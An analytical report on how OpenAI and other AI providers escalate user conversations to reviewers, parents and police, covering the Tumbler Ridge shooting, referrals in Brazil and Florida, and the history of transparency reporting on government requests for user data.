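# Transparency Reporting on How AI Providers Escalate User Conversations

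## How a user conversation gets escalated

Providers, the companies that run AI chat services, automatically scan what their users write for signs of danger or rule-breaking. They send some conversations to human reviewers and pass a small number to outsiders, such as police, child-protection bodies or a user's parents. Escalation means either of these steps. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, have both reported users to police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas.

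A provider can mistakenly send police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller or venting after a bad day, or it can fail to report a real plan to kill. Outsiders can't easily tell how often either happens, because the decisions are made inside the company and concern private conversations. Most of the figures that providers publish count government requests and leave out what providers report on their own initiative. Transparency reporting on escalation is meant to fill this gap with published figures.

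### From a flag to a call to police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how the company handles possible violence. OpenAI first uses automated tools to check users' words and behaviour. These tools include classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. When a tool marks a conversation or account as possibly dangerous or against the rules, that mark is called a flag. The rules are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November. OpenAI also receives user reports and outside notices, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

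Trained staff then assess the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the person meant, and people discuss violence with ChatGPT for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons. The company limits what reviewers can see and has them work inside secure systems.

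Under the stated process, then, a person assesses every flag. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team with millions of messages to review and no hope of keeping up. If that is right, how quickly flags are reviewed matters as much as the criteria, because a reviewer who reaches an imminent threat a week late may be too late to prevent harm.

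A reviewer can dismiss the flag, lower its priority, find a violation, or pass the case up for closer review. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, and it can also shut the person's other accounts and watch for new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user, so a ban does not mean that police were alerted. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* recounted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge because the company had banned an account without alerting police.

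OpenAI investigates in depth only the limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies police. A report that a provider sends to police on its own initiative is called a referral.

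OpenAI has changed the wording of that last test. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that OpenAI "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat of "serious physical harm to others". By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the words "may" and "serious physical". It also explained that month that its criteria are flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. This suggests a lower threshold than before, but it could also be loose drafting, and nobody outside the company can tell which from the text alone.

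OpenAI added another branch in the autumn of 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. An automatic ending is not an escalation in the sense used above, because it doesn't move the conversation to anyone else. It does change what reaches the reviewers, since a user cut off early may calm down or carry on somewhere OpenAI cannot see.

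### Self-harm and child abuse

Conversations about suicide and self-harm are handled differently, and most stay within the chat, without anyone else being alerted. ChatGPT shows the user crisis resources: the 988 line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and a directory of helplines elsewhere.

OpenAI may also alert parents, who have been able to link their accounts with their teenagers' since September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) states that a small trained team reviews signs of self-harm before the company alerts a parent. The current help page, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, lists two further grounds for an alert, which are behaviour that may be linked to disordered eating and the deactivation of a teenager's account over conversations about violence. Reviewers check the self-harm and eating cases before OpenAI alerts a parent,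 but deactivations may follow a different procedure. Parents get a brief description of the concern and no transcript. The teenager can stop the alerts at any time by unlinking the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent when this happens.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in equivalent for adults. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role. If the automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first. Reviewers then aim to review the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that self-harm came up, again without any of the chat.

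These arrangements mostly don't involve the police. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy. A month later it said it was working out when to contact police or emergency services about a teenager, for example if a life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. In April 2026 it described notifying police only about risks to others, and neither repeated nor withdrew the earlier statement. Its current policy therefore seems to be to refer threats to others but not self-harm, with a possible exception for teenagers that it has not fully explained. A total for police referrals would tell readers almost nothing about how OpenAI handles suicidal users, so those cases need to be counted separately.

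Providers in the United States report suspected child sexual exploitation through a separate channel, the CyberTipline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, far more than the "over 200" police referrals that the company announced for the third quarter. Much of the difference probably comes from the detection method, because hash-matching can recognise a known image automatically, whereas someone has to judge what the writer of a threat intends. OpenAI released a new detection tool in November 2026 with *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

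### Reports a provider starts, and data it hands over on request

The provider initiates a referral, whereas a government request starts when an authority already interested in someone asks the provider for data. The two are easy to confuse because both end with police obtaining a user's conversation, but different rules govern them.

Under its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI's US company requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it discloses non-content data, meaning information about a user other than their conversations (OpenAI, 2026). It requires a search warrant or equivalent before it discloses the conversations. An authority can make an emergency request without ordinary legal process if it says life or safety is in danger. The official has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time to obtain legal process and show how the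 data would help avert the harm. OpenAI then decides case by case whether to disclose the data.

Under this policy, OpenAI promises to tell users about a government demand before it complies, unless the law forbids telling them or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. Its April 2026 description of referrals contains no such promise, so users may first learn from the police that OpenAI referred them. The policy's emergency exception covers danger to any person, including the user, so police who ask about a suicidal user could obtain data that OpenAI, under its 2025 position, would not have volunteered.

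The same user can appear in the figures for both referrals and requests, because police who receive a referral may come back with a warrant for the rest of the account. Adding the two figures would count that user twice. Using the number of requests to estimate the number of referrals would be worse, since a provider could refer hundreds of users and receive hardly any requests, or the reverse.

US law also treats the two kinds of provider-initiated report differently. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. The statute does not require providers to search for such material, so the number of reports depends partly on how hard each company searches. For other content, the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving the contents of communications to the government without legal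 process. An exception in 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8) permits disclosure when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it without delay. Because the exception does not require disclosure, a provider that sees a threat and does not report it has not breached this provision.

As of May 2026, chatbot companies had no clear legal obligation to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026), a secondary source that relies on press coverage. Safety reporting laws had already been proposed by then, so this may have changed. State legislatures have moved faster on self-harm. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* reports that nearly a dozen states now require operators of "companion chatbots" to detect suicidal expression and connect the user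 with crisis resources. Most of the laws also require operators to report aggregate figures on these referrals, which direct the user to help and do not notify police. None of the laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

### What an outside check has to answer

A transparency report is a periodic publication of figures on government requests, moderation decisions or both. OpenAI's report for July to December 2025 is typical of those on government requests. For each type of request (non-content, content and emergency), it gives the number of requests received, requests that led to disclosure and accounts affected. OpenAI received 224 non-content requests in that half-year and disclosed data in response to 146 of them, or 65%.

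A reader can work out that percentage because the report includes the denominator, 224, which is the total from which the count is drawn. OpenAI's figure for police referrals has no denominator, so a reader can't calculate a rate. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company didn't give the number of users or conversations behind the total. The company also didn't break the figure down by categories such as type of harm, country, age group, detection method or outcome.

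The choice of denominator also matters. If 200 referrals came from 400 in-depth investigations, investigators would be referring half the cases they open, and most of the filtering would have to happen earlier, by reviewers or software. If the 200 came from 20,000 investigations, the investigators would be doing most of the filtering. (Both investigation totals are invented.) Dividing the referrals by all of ChatGPT's users gives the same tiny fraction in both cases and doesn't show at which stage most cases are filtered out.

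Anyone who wants to check a provider's practice from outside needs answers to five questions:

1. How many conversations does the provider escalate, at each stage?
2. What threshold does a case have to meet before it moves on?
3. How accurate are the decisions?
4. How evenly do escalations and errors fall across groups of users?
5. Does the provider's practice follow its published policy?

The first question only requires counting, so a provider with working records should be able to answer it. The threshold question is harder, because published wording such as "imminent and credible" allows very different decisions and a sensible threshold depends on who receives the report. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alarm a parent for no reason, and has argued that this is better than staying silent. An unnecessary visit from armed police does much more harm than an awkward conversation at home,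 so one would expect a higher threshold for reports to police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI promised to keep analysing how it assesses such risk and the transparency of its reports to police.

Accuracy covers two kinds of error. A mistaken escalation is a case passed on although the user posed no real danger. A missed case is a real danger that nobody flagged, or that someone flagged and a reviewer then dismissed. Mistaken escalations leave a file, but a danger that no system flagged doesn't appear in the provider's own counts, so a fall in referrals could mean that users are safer or that the software is missing more dangers. Hanson gives an example from testing in which a chatbot received the message "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen", treated it as a philosophical query and offered no crisis resources. An operator whose software behaves like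 that will report a low number of crisis referrals without intending to mislead.

Overall accuracy can also hide who is most affected by errors. If a classifier handled American slang well and Brazilian slang badly, Brazilians would experience more of both kinds of mistake, but the worldwide average would barely change. Speed can also differ between countries after detection. OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts with Canadian police so that referrals would arrive quickly, and a threatened person in a country without such an arrangement may wait longer for the same warning.

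The description of every stage above relies on OpenAI's own account of what it does, and there is already reason to test that account. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the parental alerts had not worked as promised. Someone had to trigger the safeguard and check whether the alert arrived, because a count of the alerts OpenAI did send could not have exposed the failure.

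## What news, lawsuits and company statements reveal about police referrals

Outsiders can test a parental alert by triggering it, but they can't safely test police referrals, because a convincing fake threat could bring armed officers to someone's door. Most public knowledge of referrals comes from cases that reached the news or the courts. There are also two totals for OpenAI's referrals, one from the Wall Street Journal and one from the company. In the case with the most public detail, OpenAI decided not to call the police.

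### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. An automated system flagged the posts and passed them to staff. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Management decided against it, and the company blocked the account. A spokesperson said the activity had not met OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

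On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the flag, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting, the 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before dying by suicide.

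The detection software flagged the account, and people reviewed it. The chance to warn police was lost at the last step, when the company decided not to refer the account. What was wrong with that decision is harder to establish, because Van Rootselaar may already have been planning an attack in June 2025, or she may have begun months later, after the ban had ended her use of that account.

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits over the shooting, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. In early September 2026, lawyers announced 30 more on behalf of witnesses. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had walked away from mediation, The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Mediation is usually private, while plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand internal documents,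 so outsiders may learn more because mediation failed.

The province sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages to pay for the recovery, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its most serious allegation is that members of the safety team recommended contacting police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

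That goes further than a report that staff "discussed" a referral and management declined. If staff decided the case didn't meet the threshold, the threshold was probably too high. If they recommended a referral and executives overruled them, a lower threshold might not have helped, because executives could still have refused. But the province's complaint cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's account. No court has tested either version yet.

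The province also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That depends on what police would have done. In June 2025 they would have learned of a user who had described gun violence but whom OpenAI did not consider an imminent danger, and they would have had to act in a way that still mattered eight months later. A referral would at least have given them the chance to do so, and they might have succeeded, for example by looking for guns in the home.

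Outsiders would need to read the chats to judge the decision fairly, but the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* covers a 90-page lawsuit that describes conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT before the killings. If the chats that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 included stories of this kind, its staff had to make a difficult judgement about whether they were reading fiction or a rehearsal for real violence. The complaint is a poor guide to how the chats looked at the time, because the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote it.

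Criminal investigators may learn more. In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that the chatbot gave only information that was already public. The company says it shared the relevant chats with police after the shooting, according to Particle News. That doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had seen a warning beforehand, which was also the question in the Tumbler Ridge case.

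### From 15 to 30 referrals a year to over 200 in a quarter

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a disagreement inside OpenAI about how often to contact police. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of that report, says that staff at a meeting pushed for more referrals than the 15 to 30 the company typically made each year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the company made about one referral a year for every 30 to 60 million weekly users.

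On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace, it would make more than 800 a year, about 27 times the top of the Journal's range and 53 times the bottom. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so readers can't tell whether referrals rose steadily, jumped after Tumbler Ridge or spiked only that quarter. OpenAI also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

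User growth can explain only a small part of the increase. If the Journal's range describes the period around February 2026, a 27-fold rise from user growth alone would require about 24 billion weekly users, roughly three times the world's population.

OpenAI's looser wording of April 2026 suggests that it may have lowered its threshold for police referrals. After a mass shooting and a public apology, reviewers may also have become more willing to refer cases to police under the same wording, which published policies would not show.

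Or the software may have got better at finding dangerous users. OpenAI said in April that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern. A system that reads whole conversations, or several by the same person, would find people missed by a system that checks single messages. More reviewers would also find more dangerous users if flags had been waiting unread.

The two figures may also cover different things. OpenAI has not explained what it counts as one referral. A single user could account for several if the company contacts both the FBI and a local police force, or sends an update when the user writes something new. OpenAI's total might also include chats it volunteered after an attack. The Journal's range could cover fewer kinds of cases, for example if its sources were thinking only of those that reached senior staff.

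Suppose OpenAI's investigators used to examine 1,000 serious cases a quarter and refer 7 of them to police. (All case numbers here are invented.) If they now refer 200 out of the same 1,000, they have greatly lowered the threshold, and police are hearing about many people whom OpenAI used to consider not dangerous enough to report. That would mainly worry people who fear needless police visits. If new software instead sends the investigators about 28,600 cases and they still refer 0.7% of them, they also make about 200 referrals, but the threshold hasn't changed. OpenAI must then have previously overlooked nearly everyone it would have wanted to report, which would be alarming.

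A lower threshold is the most likely main cause, judging by the timing. OpenAI loosened its wording soon after the shooting, while its staff were arguing about the threshold. But this is still a guess, because in April OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its detection methods, review processes and escalation criteria, among other things, and several of these probably changed at once.

### Two referrals that led to arrests

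OpenAI said in October that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It linked to two news reports in support, one about a farmer in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

The BBC saw some of the Brazilian man's messages and reported his case in several languages, including in BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026). Over almost two months, the 36-year-old farmer wrote to ChatGPT about what police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. In one message he claimed to have offered someone 50,000 to kill him and the boy. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which notified the Brazilian authorities. The Ministry of Justice passed the case to police in Espírito Santo state, who arrested him three days later, on 19 June 2026. The police hurried because he had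 allegedly planned to kill his son by the 20th.

Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose. Brenno Andrade, head of the state's cybercrime police station, said the findings corroborated everything the platform had provided. The farmer denies intending to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August because the investigation was running late. By mid-September prosecutors had not charged him, though he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. Under Brazilian law a crime normally requires that the person has begun to carry it out, and police were still examining his phone for signs that he had, such as contact with a hired killer.

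This case raises the opposite worry to Tumbler Ridge, because a man who may have committed no crime lost almost two months of freedom over messages to a chatbot. But it would be premature to call the referral mistaken, since a person can be dangerous before breaking Brazilian law, and the noose is consistent with the suicide in the alleged plan. Forensic tests on the bottles might strengthen or weaken the police case, but even if they find nothing, nobody will know what would have happened on 20 June if the police had not intervened.

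The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's side of the conversation. Andrade confirms that the police never received ChatGPT's replies, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian republication of the BBC's report. OpenAI didn't explain why when the BBC asked. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that investigators need the whole exchange to see whether the chatbot merely reacted to the user or steered the conversation. If ChatGPT had proposed the ideas and the man had played along, his messages would look less like a plan. The replies are also evidence about OpenAI's product, so the company has an interest in what the police see.

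Fernandes thinks the referral was understandable because the alleged victim was a specific child whom police could identify. She warns against routinely opening investigations based on an AI system's interpretation, since almost anyone could then be suspected over a fantasy or an outburst. Patricia Peck, a specialist in digital law, argues that a company has an ethical and sometimes a legal duty to act once a conversation points to a particular victim, available means and an immediate risk. OpenAI's flexible criteria don't require all three. The farmer's case was a strong one by Peck's test, but some of OpenAI's other referrals might not meet it.

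The Florida report appears to concern a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, drawing on a police affidavit, reports that he had allegedly described such plans since March 2026, including one to wait by her car and shoot her when she came back from volleyball. In May the FBI told police in Palm Beach County that OpenAI had been in touch. Officers identified the woman and learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since they broke up, which gave them evidence of a crime that didn't depend on the chats. He received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

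This is the stronger of OpenAI's two examples, but the warning reached local police late. In a March conversation, the man reportedly told ChatGPT that he would kill her "by the end of this month". The local police heard about him in May, weeks after that deadline. The delay may have arisen at OpenAI, at the FBI or at both. Publishing the time between the first flag and the referral would show how much of the delay was OpenAI's.

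The Daily Wire, quoting The Palm Beach Post, reported that the Florida logs also contained only the user's messages. Two cases in two countries suggest that OpenAI routinely leaves out the chatbot's replies, although its public description of referrals doesn't mention this. A deputy who read the Florida logs saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning in them, so one side of a chat can be enough to justify urgent action, though it is a weaker basis for a trial.

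Neither man was among the "over 200", because both were arrested before the third quarter began on 1 July. OpenAI backed a claim about its recent referrals with two older ones, and the public knows of no outcome for the referrals in the announced total.

### The promised Community Safety Report

In the same October statement, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says the report will describe how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and similar problems, and how well its safeguards work. The report will also include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data to support these findings".

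OpenAI has not said which figures it will publish. Rijo notes that the company did not commit to reporting referrals by country, account bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ended automatically or the error rate of the system that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI promised to share "meaningful findings" and will decide which findings qualify, so a report with one new total and a few selected examples would keep the promise as written.

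If OpenAI gives a total for each quarter, the first edition should show whether referrals rose or fell after the third quarter. The automatic endings will complicate that comparison, because OpenAI planned to introduce them a few weeks after the October statement. The edition won't cover the first half of 2026, when the company changed its wording, so readers won't be able to compare referrals before and after that change unless OpenAI adds older figures.

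Until then, the October total is the only figure available. OpenAI's transparency page doesn't include a count of police referrals. Readers can't use OpenAI's total to estimate what other companies do, and the case of the Florida woman who used Claude doesn't show how many other users Anthropic has reported.

### Which cases become public

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible. Tumbler Ridge shows that software can flag a future killer and a dozen employees can discuss the account without anyone telling the police. The Brazilian case shows that a referral can put someone in custody for weeks without a charge. Unlike a total, cases like these also show where in the process to look. The question of ChatGPT's missing replies came up only because journalists followed two referrals as far as the police.

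Public cases can't show how often any of this happens, because they are so unusual. The cases above came to light through killings, arrests or leaks. If officers visit a novelist, see that the threat was a scene from a thriller and leave, there is no court file for a reporter to find, and the novelist may prefer to keep quiet. The same is true when OpenAI bans someone for violent messages and that person never hurts anyone, which may well be the most common kind of case.

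Selective news coverage probably makes referrals look better than they are. OpenAI's failure to report a killer is widely covered, and the local press often covers a referral that leads to an arrest, but needless police visits mostly stay hidden. People who follow the news will therefore see far more reasons to increase referrals than to reduce them. Company statements and lawsuits are selective too, since OpenAI links to arrests and plaintiffs' lawyers describe the chats that look worst.

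Knowing the outcome also distorts the view of a single decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 2025 OpenAI banned 1,000 people for chats like Van Rootselaar's and that one of them went on to kill. Referring them all would have given police a chance to stop one attack, but it would also have meant investigating 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. If OpenAI had banned only ten such people, there would have been nine needless investigations, which most people would accept for the same chance. The employees who debated the case in June 2025 may have had some idea which situation they were in. To judge their decision, the families, the province and the courts need to know how many people OpenAI banned for similar chats, and OpenAI has not published that number.

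## Reports on government requests for user data

OpenAI publishes how often governments ask for its users' data, but not how many people it bans for violent chats. Anthropic also reports on government requests. Both companies use a format that Google introduced in 2010 to show what governments were demanding from it, which largely explains why the reports omit the companies' own referrals.

### Google's first count

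On 20 April 2010, Google launched an online tool that showed how many requests it had received from governments between July and December 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *Google fights online censorship with new government requests tool* (2010) reported that the tool broke down requests to remove content by country and product, and requests for user data by country alone. US authorities made 3,580 requests for data in those six months, according to The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010). David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, hoped the tool would "shine some light on the scale and scope" of government requests and that other companies would follow.

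In the first version, Google counted only requests from criminal investigations and didn't reveal how often it complied, according to Associated Press' *Google discloses demands for censorship, user data* (2010). Search Engine Land's *Google Opens Tool Showing Government Requests For Data* adds that Google omitted countries with fewer than 30 such requests for user data. Help Net Security's *Google shines a light on government requests* says Google did this because publishing a small number might jeopardise an ongoing investigation.

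Ozer (2010), in *Google Announces New Tool To Track Information Requests From Governments*, welcomed the tool on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had been asking companies for figures on government requests for years. Google soon added compliance rates, which gave readers some information about Google's conduct as well as the government's. In the second half of 2010, Google received 4,601 requests from the United States and complied with 94% of them, according to the ACLU's *Google's Transparency Tool Exposes Government Demands for Personal Information*.

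Other companies were slow to copy the idea. According to a count cited in *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022), two technology companies had transparency reports in 2012 and 71 had them in 2020. Many began reporting after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked classified documents about government surveillance.

### Bands that start at zero

The Snowden leak also led the US government to relax its secrecy rules. Until 2014 it classified even the total number of national security demands that a company received, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). These demands are mainly national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The FBI can use the letters to obtain metadata such as subscriber and billing records, but not the content of messages.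 FISA orders can also compel a company to hand over content, and usually need approval from a special court.

In early 2014 the Director of National Intelligence allowed companies to publish approximate totals, and Congress wrote a version of this into law in 2015. Section 1874 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lets a company choose one of four formats:

| How often | What the company counts | Width of band |
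|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Letters, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders separately, with some further detail | 1,000 |
| Every six months | Letters, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders separately | 500 |
| Every six months | All demands combined | 250 |
| Once a year, at least a year late | All demands combined | 100 |

A company that reports in narrower bands must give less detail about the type of demand, and to use the narrowest band it must also wait before publishing. In the two formats that separate the types, a company must leave the first FISA order it receives for a new product out of its figures for 540 days.

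Every band starts at zero, so a company that received no demands and one that received 99 both publish "0–99". The court gave the example of a company with one FISA content order, three FISA non-content orders and no letters. Using bands of 500, it would have to publish "0–499" three times.

Twitter wanted to publish more, and in April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact numbers, including zero where that was true, and narrower ranges such as 1–99 and 1–24. A range that starts at one instead of zero shows readers that there was at least one demand. The FBI replied that the figures were classified, but that Twitter could say that only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of its users was affected. Twitter sued in October 2014.

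Twitter lost in the appeals court in March 2023. The judges agreed that the government was restricting Twitter's speech because of its content, which US courts permit only when the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They found that this restriction met that standard. A senior FBI official had argued that exact figures would show adversaries whether surveillance of a platform was growing and whether it included content, which would help them choose a safe way to communicate. If Twitter published such figures, other companies would too, and adversaries could compare them.

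The court relied mainly on classified evidence, which the government refused to show to Twitter's lawyer even after he passed a background check. The two judges who wrote opinions, Bress and VanDyke, disagreed mostly about whether that evidence was needed. VanDyke thought the unclassified declarations were enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, which uses the company's new name.

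The digital rights group EFF, which had submitted a brief in the case, called the ruling "disappointing" and "dangerous". It fears that the government will use the same reasoning to silence other people who are drawn into investigations against their will. The age of the figures is another reason to doubt the ruling, since they were more than nine years old by then and it is hard to see how a terrorist could have used them. However, the judges had seen evidence that the public has not.

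Section 1874 covers only demands that a company receives, not reports it makes on its own initiative, so it gives AI providers no reason to keep their number of referrals secret or to publish it in bands. A provider worried about exposing individuals could use methods that preserve more detail, such as adding a little random noise or withholding only the smallest counts.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's reports have a row for each type of request: non-content (for data such as a user's name, email address and payment information), content and emergency.

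| OpenAI, period | Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Share | Accounts with data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 | 75% | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 | 77% | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 | 65% | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 | 83% | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | – | – | – |
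| | Content | 146 | – | – | – |
| | Emergency | 28 | – | – | – |

OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, 309 in the second half of 2025, and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to the headline figures on its transparency page, which don't include disclosures. That is an 11-fold rise in 18 months. The latest total is still less than one request per million weekly users, and less than a quarter of the number Google received from the United States alone in the second half of 2009.

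In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data most often in response to content requests and least often in response to emergency requests. This is roughly what one would expect, since a judge has usually approved a search warrant before the company receives it, many subpoenas don't need a judge's approval, and emergency requests come without any legal process.

OpenAI may have rejected some of the remaining requests as invalid, found no matching account for others, and still been working on a few when the half-year ended. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the remaining requests shouldn't all be counted as refusals. The nine emergency requests that led to no disclosure could include one that OpenAI wrongly rejected during a real emergency, or all nine could have failed because police had the wrong email address.

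The figures also don't show which governments received data. Under its policy, OpenAI's US company may comply with a foreign legal demand if the demand would bind a company in the requesting country and complying is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Checking whether OpenAI follows this policy would require at least a breakdown by country, which Google offered in 2010 but OpenAI doesn't provide. The reports also exclude demands from private parties, such as a lawyer who wants someone's chats for a divorce or business dispute. Those demands must follow a separate procedure, described by OpenAI (2026).

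### Anthropic's much smaller numbers

In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received one request for non-content data and disclosed nothing. It received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 non-content requests and 2 content requests, and provided data in response to 7 of the non-content requests (35%) and both content requests. There were no emergency requests.

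Anthropic disclosed data in response to 35% of requests, compared with OpenAI's 65% for the same type of request in the same period. Anthropic's 20 requests are too few to establish that it is stricter, and six more disclosures would have made the two shares equal. Anthropic also asks authorities to approach the customer directly where possible, which could lower its share if many of the requests concerned business customers, even if it is no more protective of ordinary users.

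The account totals are not comparable either. Anthropic counts every account covered by a request, even if it disclosed no data, while OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed.

Anthropic reports how many preservation requests it receives, in which an authority asks the company to keep data it might otherwise delete while the authority obtains a warrant or other legal process. It received seven in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. OpenAI also accepts these requests and will keep the data for 90 days, then another 90 if asked, but it doesn't publish how many it gets.

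Anthropic uses the annual format for national security demands and reports 0–99 for both 2023 and 2024, so its report on the second half of 2025 contains the band for 2024. OpenAI uses the six-monthly format and reports 0–249 for the second half of 2025, a more recent period but a wider band. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2024 had no national security section. OpenAI may have received its first demand between the two reports, or it may have adopted standard wording as it grew.

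### What an older platform adds

Automattic, which owns the blogging platform Tumblr, publishes more detail on a similar number of requests. One of its Tumblr reports covers 119 requests for user information from eight countries. The United States made 111 of them, and Automattic provided some or all of the information in 85% of those cases. It provided nothing to the other seven countries. Of all the requests, 44% were search warrants, 41% were subpoenas and 13% were emergency requests. Automattic's report for the second half of 2025 also gives its median response time, in hours, for requests from EU countries, as EU law requires.

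Unusually, Automattic describes some of the requests it refused. The FBI made an emergency request about a user who had threatened to "kill Zionist". Automattic refused because the threat was general and hyperbolic, with no specific target, date, time, location or means. The FBI also asked about a user who idolised the Columbine High School shooters and had expressed a possible desire to commit a school shooting. Automattic decided there was too little evidence of immediate danger.

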